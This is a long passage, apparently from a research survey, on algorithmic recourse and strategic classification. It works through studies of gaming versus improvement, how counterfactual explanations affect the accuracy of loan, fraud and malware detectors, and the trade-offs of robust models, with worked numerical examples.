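Most recourse methods ignore the true label. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) object that such methods can recommend gaming. They imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid and turns those visitors away. A visitor with a cough might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the hospital would have let her in if she hadn't been coughing. She could take cough drops and get in, but she would be just as likely to be infected.

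Their method looks for the cheapest action that is likely to make the true label favourable. For an action a, it calculates

γ(a) = P(Y after the action = 1 | do(a), x before the action)

This is the probability that the person's true label will be favourable after the action, given the features they had before it. The term do(a) means that the person actually carries out the action, so estimating its effects requires a causal model. Comparing people who already have different features would not be enough. People without coughs are healthier on average, but suppressing a cough doesn't cure the illness causing it.

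Suppose cough drops cost 1 and leave the visitor with a 60% chance of being uninfected, while vaccination costs 3 and raises that chance to 90% on her next visit. Either would get her in. An ordinary counterfactual method would recommend the cough drops because they cost less. If the hospital requires the chance of being uninfected, γ(a), to be at least 85%, the improvement-focused method recommends vaccination.

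The calculation needs a full set of equations describing how the variables affect one another. König and colleagues also offer a version that needs only a diagram of what causes what, provided that no unmeasured factor influences several of the variables. This version estimates the effect of the action on people who match the recipient in every feature the action can't change. For vaccination, these could be people from the same area. The advice is less personal because it can't take into account the visitor's own symptoms, which vaccination might affect.

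A person who improves may still get rejected if the model's prediction doesn't reflect the improvement. In the personal version of König and colleagues' method, the institution avoids this by predicting with the causal equations and the person's earlier features, so a guarantee of improvement becomes a guarantee of acceptance. In the simpler version, an accurate ordinary model is enough. On synthetic and partly synthetic data, their method led to both improvement and acceptance, whereas existing methods did not. The guarantees depend on correct causal knowledge, which an institution may not have.

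The argument against advising people to game a model is persuasive for loans. If a bank promises to approve applicants who follow such advice, it makes a "binding commitment to misclassification". If it makes no promise, the advice may be out of date by the time the applicant returns.

### Retraining after people respond

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, examine what happens when an institution gives advice, people follow it, and the institution retrains on the results. The institution scores people with a weighted sum of their features, w·x. It recommends to each person the action a that maximises

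w·(x + Δx(a)) − c(a)/κ

where Δx(a) is the resulting change in the features, c(a) is the cost of the action, and a larger κ makes every action cheaper. The action may also change the true outcome, which in this model is a number such as the likelihood of repayment.

Changing one feature can change others. In the equations behind the synthetic loan data, each extra unit of education raises income by 0.5 units, and each extra unit of income raises savings by 1.5 units, so an extra unit of education raises savings by 0.75 units. These effects resemble the side-effect features that Pierazzi and colleagues describe for edited programs, except that here the institution can calculate them in advance.

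If the cost of each change grows with its square, the best action has a simple formula that doesn't include the person's features, so everyone gets the same advice, whether their score is high or low. This is a big simplification compared with counterfactual explanations, which start from the individual case.

A model is stable if retraining it on the data people produce in response to it gives the same model. An invented example with one feature shows why gaming matters for stability. The feature has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the true outcome equals the feature, so the model's best initial weight on it is 1. Suppose the advice leads everyone to raise the feature by w, the model's weight on it.

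If people game a feature by raising it without changing their true outcomes, retraining by least squares changes its weight from w to 1/(1 + w²). Starting at 1, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at about 0.68. If raising the feature raises the true outcome by the same amount, the weight stays at 1 each time the model is retrained. Retraining therefore makes the model rely less on a feature that people game, and advice based on the old weights goes out of date.

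The size of this effect depends on how the model is set up. The score in this example, as in the paper, has no constant term. If it had one, retraining could subtract the increase that everyone shares and keep the weight at 1, and people would have spent effort on a change that gained them nothing.

Avasarala and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if κ is small enough. With the constants they estimated from their data, the proof covers only values of κ below about 0.00000001, at which people would hardly change anything. In practice, retraining did much better than the proof guarantees. On the synthetic loan data, full retraining settled quickly for small κ but did not settle when κ was 5, 10 or 15. On records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds for every value they tried. A slower method that adjusted the model in small steps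 made steady progress on both datasets.

After people had responded to each model, the stable models predicted outcomes better than a model trained only on the original data. The advantage grew as actions became easier to take. This supports the claim that institutions should plan for people's responses.

The evidence that causal advice reduces gaming is weaker, because the experiments didn't compare it with advice that ignores causes. For the Taiwanese clients, the researchers also estimated each feature's effect by regression on existing records, so a feature that is only correlated with repayment could be mistaken for a cause. Their default settings treat the credit limit as the easiest feature for a client to change, although the bank sets it.

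### Classifiers that reward improvement

An institution can also try to choose a classifier that makes improvement more attractive. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, divide features into three kinds. People can't change immutable features, such as age. Changing an improvable feature, such as education, affects the true label, while changing a manipulable feature doesn't. They treat a feature as manipulable if its effect is unknown.

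The training method minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the share of people the classifier would get wrong if everyone changed only manipulable features. The second is λ times the share of people who couldn't get a favourable decision by changing only improvable features. A larger λ gives more weight to offering people an honest way to succeed, but if it is too large, the classifier accepts everyone.

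People will usually mix improvement and gaming if they can. Suppose an applicant needs two more points, and each unit of education (improvement) or social media activity (gaming) adds one point. A unit of education takes 1 unit of effort and a unit of social media activity takes 0.5, and the total effort is the square root of the sum of the two efforts squared. Improvement alone would take 2 units of effort. The easiest option is 0.4 units of education and 1.6 units of social media activity, which takes only about 0.89 units of effort and gets four-fifths of the points from gaming.

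Chen and colleagues prove that people will exploit any manipulable feature the model gives weight to. The only sure way to prevent this is to leave such features out. That may be acceptable for a lender with plenty of other information, but a bank detecting fraud would have to ignore a payment's amount, shop and country, because a thief can influence all three. In tests, Chen and colleagues' method led to more improvement and less gaming than existing methods, with similar accuracy.

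Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, add uncertainty about whether a change will work. Each person can game, improve or do nothing. Improvement costs more but tends to raise the score further. Suppose that gaming costs 0.1 and adds between 0 and 10 points, improvement costs 0.4 and adds between 10 and 20, and all amounts in each range are equally likely. If acceptance is worth 1, the expected gains are as follows:

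| Points needed | Gaming | Improvement | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Gaming |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Improvement |
| 15 | −0.1 | 0.1 | Improvement |
| 18 | −0.1 | −0.2 | Nothing |

People just short of the threshold choose gaming because it takes little effort and will probably be enough, while people further away choose improvement because they need the larger boost it gives. If improvement took much more effort, nobody would choose it.

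Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under several assumptions about scores and costs, a firm that anticipates these responses sets a stricter threshold than one that doesn't. The stricter threshold reduces gaming by unqualified people and, if improvement is affordable, leads more people to improve. It also increases gaming by qualified people who would have passed the looser threshold without it. This benefits the firm, which wants to accept them, but they bear the cost of gaming.

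### Fraudsters and innocent customers

A card thief can improve almost nothing, since spending less or choosing a different shop doesn't make a payment authorised. The only improvement is to stop, which the thief can work out without a counterfactual explanation. Malware authors can at least delete the harmful code, but that code is usually why they wrote the program.

Innocent people have nothing to improve either. MacKenzie's program was harmless with the home-made certificate and harmless without it. Since removing the certificate could change the verdict but not the true label, the causal definitions count this as gaming, just like a thief's switch to a domestic shop:

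| Change | True label before and after | New verdict | Causal category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant pays off debts | Unlikely to repay, then likely | Correct | Improvement |
| Applicant exaggerates income | Unlikely to repay both times | Wrong | Gaming |
| Thief switches to a domestic shop | Fraudulent both times | Wrong | Gaming |
| MacKenzie removes his certificate | Harmless both times | Correct | Gaming |

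The last two rows are in the same category, but a detector's owner wants to prevent one and should welcome the other. The earlier misclassification criterion separates them, because only the thief gets a wrong verdict. The causal definitions cause less trouble for loans because researchers usually imagine an applicant who was rightly rejected. An applicant who was wrongly rejected is in the same position as MacKenzie.

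The methods for encouraging improvement therefore help little here. At the European bank described earlier, 29% of flagged payments were legitimate. Suppose the bank used the method of König and colleagues on a typical flagged payment and required a 90% chance that it was legitimate. None of the detector's 87 features causes a payment to be authorised, so changing them would not raise the chance above 29%, and the method could recommend nothing. The training method of Chen and colleagues does worse. With no improvable features, its second term is the share of cases that the detector flags, so a larger λ makes the detector clear more fraud.

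A customer whose payment the bank blocked by mistake needs a way to show that it was already legitimate. König and colleagues call this purpose contestability and distinguish it from recourse. An explanation that helps someone contest a decision has to reflect the model's real reasons, while recourse advice on how to improve can leave out any reason the person can't usefully act on. By the standard for contesting a decision, MacKenzie's explanation should include the home-made certificate, even though removing the certificate improves nothing.

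The original game suits detectors better than the later work on improvement does, because it assumes that true labels stay fixed, which is more reasonable for payments than for borrowers. It also compares the final verdict with the person's original true label, so the bank gains when an innocent customer changes something and gets cleared. The social burden measures what that change required of her.

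Some of those flagged by a fraud or malware detector can change their true label, and would want to. A customer who has unknowingly been passing on stolen money can stop, and a company can clean up a hacked server that is sending out spam. But a counterfactual explanation may not tell them how. The customer could make "two fewer transfers to new payees" by no longer passing on the money, or by sending it in fewer, larger amounts.

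### Different motives and costs

The standard game treats everyone with the same features alike, and clearance is worth 2 to all of them. To cover thieves and customers together, let clearance be worth v to a particular person and let each point cost them k. With a threshold of t, someone with a score of s will change their features if

k(s − t) < v

With v = 2 and k = 1, this is the earlier example. But a thief may find it easier than a customer to change a payment. A customer on holiday can't buy her dinner in her home country, whereas a thief can choose almost any shop that takes the card. Suppose the thief's cost is 0.5 per point. To stop every thief with a score above 0, the bank has to move the threshold to −4. Honest customers between −4 and −2 will change their payments to get cleared. For those between −2 and 0, the change would cost at least 2, so they do nothing and become false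 positives.

The opposite happens if a change costs the attacker more. Removing the link that makes the money, for example, might cost a spammer 4 per point. A threshold of −0.5 is then strict enough, and the cost to honest people is at most 0.5. A bank or antivirus company deciding what to explain should therefore care more about who can make a change at low cost than about how small the change is.

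The same formula covers attackers who aren't after money. Someone determined to get spyware onto a particular computer may value clearance so highly that no realistic cost would deter them. They are limited instead by which changes are possible. In the game, changes within a certain distance are then free and larger ones are impossible, which is how researchers usually set up the search for adversarial examples. The value v can also be negative, as it would be for a dishonest competitor who wants an antivirus program to flag MacKenzie's software and looks for changes that raise its score.

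In *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021) point out that strategic classification is not a zero-sum game. A bank and a reliable borrower, for example, both benefit from a loan. Levanon and Rosenfeld argue that an institution can therefore often make its classifier much better for users with only a small loss of accuracy. A bank and its honest customers likewise both want legitimate payments to go through, but a thief's gain is roughly what the bank or the cardholder loses. The bank has to use the same detector for honest customers and thieves, so an explanation that makes it easier to get a payment cleared helps whoever receives it.

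## What happens to a detector's accuracy when flagged people receive explanations?

If a bank explains every payment it blocks, thousands of people may change their payments in response, which may raise or lower the detector's error rate. Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) found in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that the error rate usually rises if the classifier is reasonably accurate, even when people honestly follow the advice in the explanations.

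### Why advice can raise the error rate

The closest counterfactual to a rejected case lies on the decision boundary, where a good classifier is least certain. People who follow their explanations exactly therefore all end up there.

Suppose a lender rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom would have repaid, so it is wrong about 10% of this group. All 1,000 then make the changes their explanations describe, reach the decision boundary and get their loans. The new error rate depends on how many of them would repay after making those changes.

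Fokkema and colleagues consider two extremes. In the compliant case, people who change their features become just like the people who already had those features. At the boundary of the best possible classifier, half of applicants repay, so about 500 of the new loans are mistakes. In the defiant case, people change their features but are no more likely to repay than before. The lender then makes 900 mistakes. (The researchers avoid the word "gaming" here because a person can follow advice in good faith and still not improve.)

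For the best possible classifier, let q be the share of all applicants who are rejected and act on the advice, and let e be the share of those people whom the lender had wrongly rejected. The overall error rate rises by

- q(½ − e) in the compliant case
- q(1 − 2e) in the defiant case

With e at 10%, that is 0.4q or 0.8q. Both are positive whenever e is below one half.

A higher error rate isn't always a worse outcome, though. In the compliant case, the lender makes more mistakes, but 500 of the 1,000 applicants now repay, compared with 100 who would have repaid before. In the defiant case, no additional applicants repay.

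### The conditions

These formulas assume that a wrongful approval and a wrongful rejection count equally, and that people on the boundary are equally likely to have either true label. Real classifiers only approximate the best possible one, so Fokkema and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect classifiers. In the defiant case, advice lowers the error rate if and only if more than half of the people who act on it were wrongly rejected.

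The compliant case needs a safety margin. If the true chances at the boundary differ from 50% by an average of ε, it is enough that at least ½ + ε of those people were rightly rejected. For an average difference of 10 percentage points, it is enough that at least 60% of the rejections were right.

Some newer methods recommend changes that go past the boundary. Fokkema and colleagues argue that this would improve accuracy only by luck, because the methods look for realistic cases without checking how likely people with the new features are to deserve approval. In the defiant case, how far people go makes no difference, because their true labels stay the same.

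A lender can also anticipate the advice by setting a stricter threshold, as in the earlier game between a bank and its customers. If everyone within a certain distance of the boundary follows the advice, the lender can move the boundary by that distance and lend to the same people as before. Explanations then leave the lowest achievable error rate unchanged in the defiant case, but can lower it in the compliant case because some borrowers have become more likely to repay.

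The defiant case describes card fraud better. But moving the decision boundary restores the detector's original classifications only if everyone at the same distance from the boundary responds to explanations in the same way, and thieves and customers may respond differently.

### Tests on simulated and real data

Fokkema and colleagues tested a range of classifiers on three simulated datasets and three real ones. The table shows some of their results. For the real data, they used Wachter's method to generate the advice.

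| Data | Classifier | Error before advice | Error after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two interlocking half-circles (simulated) | Neural network | 3% | 26% |
| A ring around a smaller ring (simulated) | Logistic regression | 52% | 36% |
| Census incomes | Logistic regression | 21% | 30% |
| Census incomes | Naive Bayes | 18% | 76% |
| Census incomes | Boosted decision trees | 15% | 5% |
| Home equity loans | Logistic regression | 27% | 40% |
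| Consumer credit | Logistic regression | 17% | 5% |

The error rate rose in most of the tests, including many that aren't in the table. The exception among the simulated datasets was logistic regression on the rings, which was already doing no better than guessing because a straight boundary can't separate one ring from another.

Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent, had an error rate of 76% after the advice. About 76% of the people in the census data have low incomes, so this is the error rate one would expect if the classifier approved everybody and nobody's income had changed. The experiment assumed the compliant case, but the recommended changes seem to have had almost no effect on people's estimated chances of a high income.

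The error rate may have fallen in some tests because the search for counterfactuals took people well past the point where a high income was a 50–50 chance. Fokkema and colleagues suggest instead that the classifier's rejections were little better than guesses, but this is less likely because it doesn't fit the boosted trees. With an overall error rate of 15% and so many low earners in the data, more than 80% of that model's rejections must have been right.

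No real person received advice in these experiments, so they test the mathematics better than they test human behaviour. The researchers moved each rejected case to its counterfactual and drew a new label for it. For the real datasets, they trained another model to estimate how likely each label was. They assumed that everyone acted on the advice, except in some of the simulated tests. If only a fixed share of people act, chosen at random, the change in the error rate shrinks in proportion.

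The consumer credit data looks the most like fraud detection, since only 7% of the people belong to the unfavourable class. Approving everyone would produce an error rate of 7%, while the logistic regression started at 17%, so at most 29% of its rejections were correct. These errors are partly by design, because the researchers gave the rare class as much total weight as the common one. The model's error rate fell after the advice, but they caution that their estimates for this dataset vary too much to confirm a decrease.

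### When most flagged payments are legitimate

Fraud is usually much rarer than 7%. Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate payments.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Cleared | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |

If the bank explains every flag, about 92% of the explanations go to innocent customers. Suppose everyone follows the advice and the bank clears all the flagged payments, but the fraudulent ones are still fraudulent and the legitimate ones still legitimate. The detector's mistakes fall from 10,090 (9,990 false alarms and 100 missed frauds) to 1,000, because it now misses every fraud. Its error rate falls from about 1% to 0.1%.

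This is consistent with the theorem for the defiant case, under which the error rate rises only if at least half of the flags are right, because here only 8% are. But the bank would get the same low error rate by switching the detector off.

Clearing every flag would have the opposite effect at the European bank described earlier. About 71% of its card-fraud detector's flags are right, so the detector's mistakes would roughly double, from about 1,700 a day to 3,400. The two banks have nearly the same fraud rate, but the invented bank's detector flags 1% of legitimate payments, while the real bank's flags about 0.03%.

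### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

The error rate gives equal weight to a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked payment, which no bank does. Suppose a missed fraud costs the hypothetical bank £500 and a wrongly blocked payment costs it £10. Clearing every flagged payment would save the bank £99,900 in wrongful blocks but lose it £450,000 to fraud.

The exact amounts don't matter much if the bank used these costs to set its threshold. With a fraud cost of L and a blocking cost of c, blocking a payment makes sense when its chance of being fraudulent is at least c/(L + c), or about 2% here. If the detector estimates these chances accurately, the bank can expect to lose at least as much by clearing every flagged payment as by blocking them all. If clearing them all would save money, the threshold was too strict, and the bank should loosen it whether or not it sends explanations.

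In practice, only some people would act on an explanation and succeed:

| Innocent customers who get through | Frauds that get through | Saved | Lost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | £99,900 | £450,000 | −£350,100 |
| 30% | 30% | £29,970 | £135,000 | −£105,030 |
| 30% | 5% | £29,970 | £22,500 | +£7,470 |
| 5% | 30% | £4,995 | £135,000 | −£130,005 |

The bank gains money overall only if flagged legitimate customers are at least 4.5 times as likely as flagged fraudsters to pass the detector because of the explanation. If the two groups are equally likely to do so, the bank loses money.

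It's hard to say whether thieves or customers would act on the explanations more often. Thieves can often change a payment more easily, and they have more reason to study the explanation. Many customers would probably use another card and never read it. But a thief might avoid contact with the bank or find that the card no longer works. The table also doesn't include the burden on customers of changing their payments.

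### One attacker, many accounts

The 92% refers to payments, not people. Most of the innocent customers would receive one explanation, but 30 fraudsters with 30 flagged payments each could account for all 900 detected frauds. Each fraudster could compare 30 explanations, which reveal much more about the detector than one does, as the earlier work on copying models found.

A fraudster can also use the same explanation more than once, or sell it. In the third row of the table, 45 frauds get through and the bank gains £7,470. If each of those explanations helped with one more fraud, the bank would lose another £22,500 and end up about £15,000 worse off.

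Lenders have already had trouble with people who use several accounts. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recount a Bloomberg story about a man who used 30 SIM cards to study how a mobile lender in Africa approved loans. After several months he had worked out enough of the algorithm to take $30,000 in one day, and then disappeared. He apparently had only the pattern of approvals to work from, so explanations might have helped him do this sooner.

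### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also ran a field experiment on what happens when people learn how a model judges them. Lenders in Kenya commonly decide on small loans by analysing how applicants use their phones. The researchers built an app that collected similar data, such as calls, texts and battery use, and 1,557 people took part. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them.

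Each week the app offered every participant a "challenge". In some weeks they didn't have to do anything, which gave the researchers a record of normal behaviour. In others the app paid them for one particular action, such as receiving calls, so that the researchers could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted that they had a high income or some other characteristic.

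In the experiment reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), researchers randomly chose which participants would see how the app made its guess. One group knew only what the app was trying to predict. The other also saw the formula in plain words, with sliders for testing how different behaviour would affect the payment. According to the paper's online appendix, focus group participants had trouble with decimals, so the app used phrases like "3 Ksh per 10 text messages". Each formula had at most three features.

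Across all the challenges, people's behaviour moved in the rewarded direction 38.5% of the time when they had to guess the formula and 75.4% of the time when they were given it. Most of the individual changes were too small to distinguish from chance, but having the formula clearly made people better at gaming the app.

The experiment compared two kinds of formula. The standard kind assumes that people won't respond to it. The "strategy-robust" kind allows for the response by giving less weight to behaviour that is easy to fake. The table gives the typical error in the payments, measured against what the app would have paid if it had known each person's true characteristics:

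| Formula | Error when secret | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased the error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. A disclosed strategy-robust formula had an error only 9.3% higher than the secret standard one. In earlier drafts on the same experiment, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported increases of 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17% and 6%. In all three drafts, disclosure reduces accuracy, and designing the formula for disclosure avoids more than half of the loss.

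If the formula pays β for each extra action of one kind, and d extra actions take effort ½cd², a person gains most at d = β/c. For outgoing texts, the estimated c was 0.035. The standard formula for income deducted 0.395 cents per text, which should lead a typical person to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The strategy-robust formula deducted only 0.107 cents, for an expected drop of about three. Calls were much harder to change, with a c of 0.48, and the two formulas paid nearly the same for them.

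The formula could be adjusted if everyone sent 11 fewer texts, but it is harder to correct for differences in people's ability to game it. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of this ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. Once people know the formula, the number of texts they send depends partly on this ability, so it predicts their income less accurately.

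The 23% does not apply directly to a fraud detector. The participants saw a whole formula, while a counterfactual explanation gives one way to change one verdict, which suggests a smaller effect. But the participants were also ordinary people with at most about $10 a week to gain, and professional criminals would presumably try harder. The formulas were poor predictors to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation in income. And since everybody in the experiment had the same reason to game the app, the results don't show whether innocent people or fraudsters would make more use of an explanation.

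No field study seems to have measured how explanations affect the accuracy of a malware or payment-fraud detector. The Kenyan experiment is the closest evidence so far, and it concerns something more like lending.

### Explanations combined with checks for cheating

An institution can also choose to explain its decisions only where it can catch cheating. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, model what might happen if lenders did this and both lenders and borrowers kept adapting. Their model uses no field data.

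In the main example, half of the borrowers are good, meaning they would repay, and half are bad. A loan is worth 50 to a borrower. A bad borrower can fake a better application at a cost of 1, or become able to repay at a cost of 5. A lender gains 10 from a good loan and loses 50 on a bad one. Moderate lenders approve every good borrower but can't detect faking. Strict lenders detect it, but they also reject good borrowers who don't spend 5 on strengthening their applications. Over time, each group shifts towards whichever strategy has been earning more.

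Without explanations, strict lenders also turn away bad borrowers who improve. Every lender becomes strict, and every bad borrower fakes unsuccessfully. The verdicts are all correct, but every good borrower pays an unnecessary cost of 5.

Couto and colleagues then let strict lenders explain their rejections, so that bad borrowers can improve and get a loan. When the model starts from an even mix of strategies, all the bad borrowers end up improving and about 65% of lenders end up strict. Good borrowers still pay the cost of 5.

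If most lenders start out moderate and there is little faking, the model cycles instead. Faking costs a bad borrower 4 less than improving but loses a loan worth 50 if the lender is strict, so improving is the better choice when more than 8% of lenders are strict. When fewer are, faking spreads. Moderate lenders then lose money, more lenders become strict, and bad borrowers go back to improving. Good borrowers end up paying nothing extra, so they do better here than in the other outcome.

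All of this depends on strict lenders being able to catch cheating after they give an explanation. If they couldn't, faking and improving would both lead to a loan, and every bad borrower would fake because it is easier. In fraud detection, a bank that could reliably recognise a thief after sending an explanation could have used the same check beforehand, unless the check is too expensive to run on every payment.

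The share of honest people matters in this model too. If more than 83% of borrowers are good, an outcome in which all lenders are moderate and every bad borrower fakes successfully also becomes stable. The general threshold is λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the loss on a bad loan and ρ is the gain on a good one. At the invented bank, where 99.9% of payments are legitimate, the equivalent outcome is stable unless a fraud costs the bank at least 999 times what it earns from a legitimate payment. When fraud is this rare, tolerating it can be more profitable than turning good customers away.

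In this model, retraining the detector more often can help faking win out. With 85% good borrowers, a gain of 20 on each good loan and no lenders offering explanations, faking won out from 30% of the starting points. This rose to 52% when lenders adapted five times as fast. The effect was similar with explanations. This is probably because strict lenders lose business from good borrowers who haven't yet strengthened their applications, and lenders that adapt quickly relax their standards before those borrowers catch up. Couto and colleagues note that an earlier study with a single institution found faster updating to be safer.

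Björkegren and colleagues used the behaviour they had measured in Kenya to simulate repeatedly retraining a standard formula on people's latest responses. After about four rounds, it performed nearly as well as the strategy-robust formula, but it then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than if they had never retrained it.

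## Can an explanation help the innocent without helping the attacker?

At the invented bank, explanations saved money only if they helped flagged customers at least 4.5 times as often as flagged fraudsters. Several researchers have tried to separate good advice from bad by recommending only changes that make the new verdict correct. This approach makes sense for loans but is harder to apply to detectors, since an innocent person has nothing to improve.

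### Advice that would convince an expert

Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a bank whose model scores loan applications but whose staff make the final decisions. An applicant who follows a counterfactual explanation might satisfy the model and still fail to convince the staff. They therefore define non-adversarial recourse as a changed case x′ that meets three conditions:

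- d(x, x′) < ε, so the new case is close to the original
- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the model's verdict changes
- f(x′) = y(x′), so the new verdict is correct

Here y is the true label, in this scenario whatever the bank's experts would decide. Freiesleben's definition of an adversarial example has the same first two conditions but requires the new verdict to be wrong. Non-adversarial recourse doesn't have to be the closest case that works, so the advice can ask for more than the minimum change.

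They tested how often existing methods produce such advice, using data on law students, German credit applicants, American home equity loans and criminal defendants. Three methods were for recourse: Wachter's method, DiCE, and one that searches a fixed grid of permitted changes. The other three were attacks: Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, and projected gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that most increases the model's error while staying within a set distance of the original case.

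The researchers had no real experts, so they simulated them. They labeled each case by finding the five most similar records in a set they had put aside, comparing only the features they had chosen as relevant, and taking the majority label. They trained the models on these labels but also gave them the irrelevant features. For German Credit, the simulated experts used five features and the model used 19. If the model accepted a change but the experts did not, the applicant increased the change by 10%, up to five times. After five increases, the change was 1.6 times its original size.

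DiCE and projected gradient descent usually did best. The other two attacks often did better than Wachter's method, and on the data about defendants, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed no extra steps to produce cases the experts approved. The attacks probably benefited from tending to make larger changes. Recourse methods minimize what the applicant has to change, so they may stop before reaching a case that an expert would approve.

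Leemann and colleagues also designed a distance measure that favours changes to relevant features. For a linear score, the closest counterfactual by ordinary straight-line distance changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Under their distance, it changes each feature in proportion to the probability that the feature affects the true label. Suppose income has a weight of 1 and a 90% chance of being relevant, while the number of contacts in the applicant's phone has a weight of 0.5 and a 20% chance. The ordinary method changes income twice as much as contacts, and theirs changes it 4.5 times as much. In practice their distance helped only slightly, and on the law school data the differences between distances were not statistically significant.

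The choice of model mattered more. When the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random, accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but applicants needed more steps to convince the experts. Training the models to resist attacks improved the advice substantially on the law school data and a little on most of the other datasets. These results fit Freiesleben's thought experiment, in which a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

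### What the simulated experts leave out

The results depend heavily on which features the researchers gave the experts. For the defendants, these were age, the number of prior offences, and whether the person reoffended within two years. A defendant can't lower the first two, and the third isn't yet known when a court decides on bail.

A bigger problem for detectors is that the simulated experts judge every case by its features alone. A loan applicant who lied about her job would count as having improved, and a thief whose payments matched those of honest customers on the chosen features would count as honest.

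Replacing the simulation with real fraud analysts wouldn't solve this. If the true label is whatever the analysts would decide, non-adversarial recourse is a payment that gets past both the detector and the analysts. That would help a thief more than an ordinary counterfactual would. To rule it out, the true label has to record whether the cardholder authorised the payment, and changing the amount or the shop can't affect that.

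### Advice backed by real cases

Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, propose a test that needs no experts. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training case without the verdict changing along the way. This is meant to exclude verdicts that the model gives only because it had no similar training data. For example, if a fraud detector cleared payments of around £3,000 at four in the morning because its training data contained none, a counterfactual that recommended such a payment would be unjustified.

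They checked for these pockets by sampling many random points around a case, out to the nearest correctly classified training case with the other verdict. They then grouped nearby points with that other verdict and looked for a connection between each group and a real case, widening the search where necessary. Depending on the dataset and model, between 29% and 81% of cases had at least one unjustified counterfactual nearby. In the criminal records dataset, an average of 27% of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified.

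Explanation methods avoided most of these pockets, though. Laugel and colleagues tested three methods on the riskiest cases, where more than a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On criminal records, at least 94% of the explanations were justified. The lowest share was 63%, on a small dataset of flower measurements.

The test can spare an innocent customer strange advice, but it does little to stop an attacker. A linear score clears all cases on one side of a straight boundary, so it has no pockets. Every counterfactual for the bank's fraud score is therefore justified, as long as the score correctly clears at least one account in the training data. "Two fewer transfers to new payees" passes the test whether the account belongs to a customer or a fraudster. Laugel and colleagues also mention early experiments suggesting that adversarial examples satisfy their definition.

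### Training a model to give better advice

*Counterfactual Training* changes the model instead of filtering its explanations. During training, the method searches for counterfactuals and adjusts the model to score them lower than real cases from the desired class. Searches on the adjusted model must then end closer to real cases to succeed. The method also trains the model to keep its original verdict on adversarial examples in which no feature has moved by more than a set limit.

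The table compares the resulting models with ordinarily trained ones on four real datasets. Implausibility is the average distance from real cases in the desired class. The last two columns are for searches that could not change a person's age (or, for the housing data, the age of the houses).

| Dataset | Implausibility | Size of the change needed | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | No clear change | No clear change | 99% before, 70% after |
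| California housing | Down 11% | Down 44% | 100% before and after |
| Credit card clients | Down 10% | Up 18% | 100% before, 74% after |
| Loan defaults | Down 11% | Down 66% | 100% before, 97% after |

The models also resisted attacks much better, but those trained on loan defaults became noticeably less accurate on unaltered cases. The researchers expect longer searches to succeed more often. They also acknowledge that plausible counterfactuals tend to require larger changes, since the method removes the easy but implausible ones.

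The size of a change is a poor way to recognise an attack on a malware detector. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) points out that a victim doesn't look at a program's bytes, so an attacker can change as many as they like if the program still works. MacKenzie's fix, by contrast, was to remove a single certificate. A rule that treats only small changes as attacks could therefore flag his honest correction and miss a heavily padded piece of malware.

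### What a robust model costs the innocent

Making a model harder to fool can also make an unfavourable decision harder to reverse. Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023) measured this effect in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*. They used adversarial training, which trains a model on the most damaging change to each case within a radius ε, and raised ε in steps from 0 to 0.3 on data about German credit, census incomes and defendants.

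As ε grew, recourse required larger changes and the searches for it succeeded less often. Above 0.2, the average success rate fell to about zero. The searches had limited resources, so they may have missed changes that would have worked. But a bank would also run a limited search, and a customer gets no explanation if the search fails.

When a payment must change more to be approved, a wrongly flagged customer has to do more to get something she should have had in the first place. She might have to halve a payment when taking £20 off would once have been enough. A stricter threshold burdens her in the same way. The bank would want to require the larger change because thieves would have to make it too.

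Robustness can also prevent some false positives. Suppose a detector clears MacKenzie's unsigned program and gives the same verdict on any version that differs only slightly. Adding a home-made certificate would then not get the program flagged. But robustness hurts people whose harmless files the detector already flags, because small changes won't clear those files.

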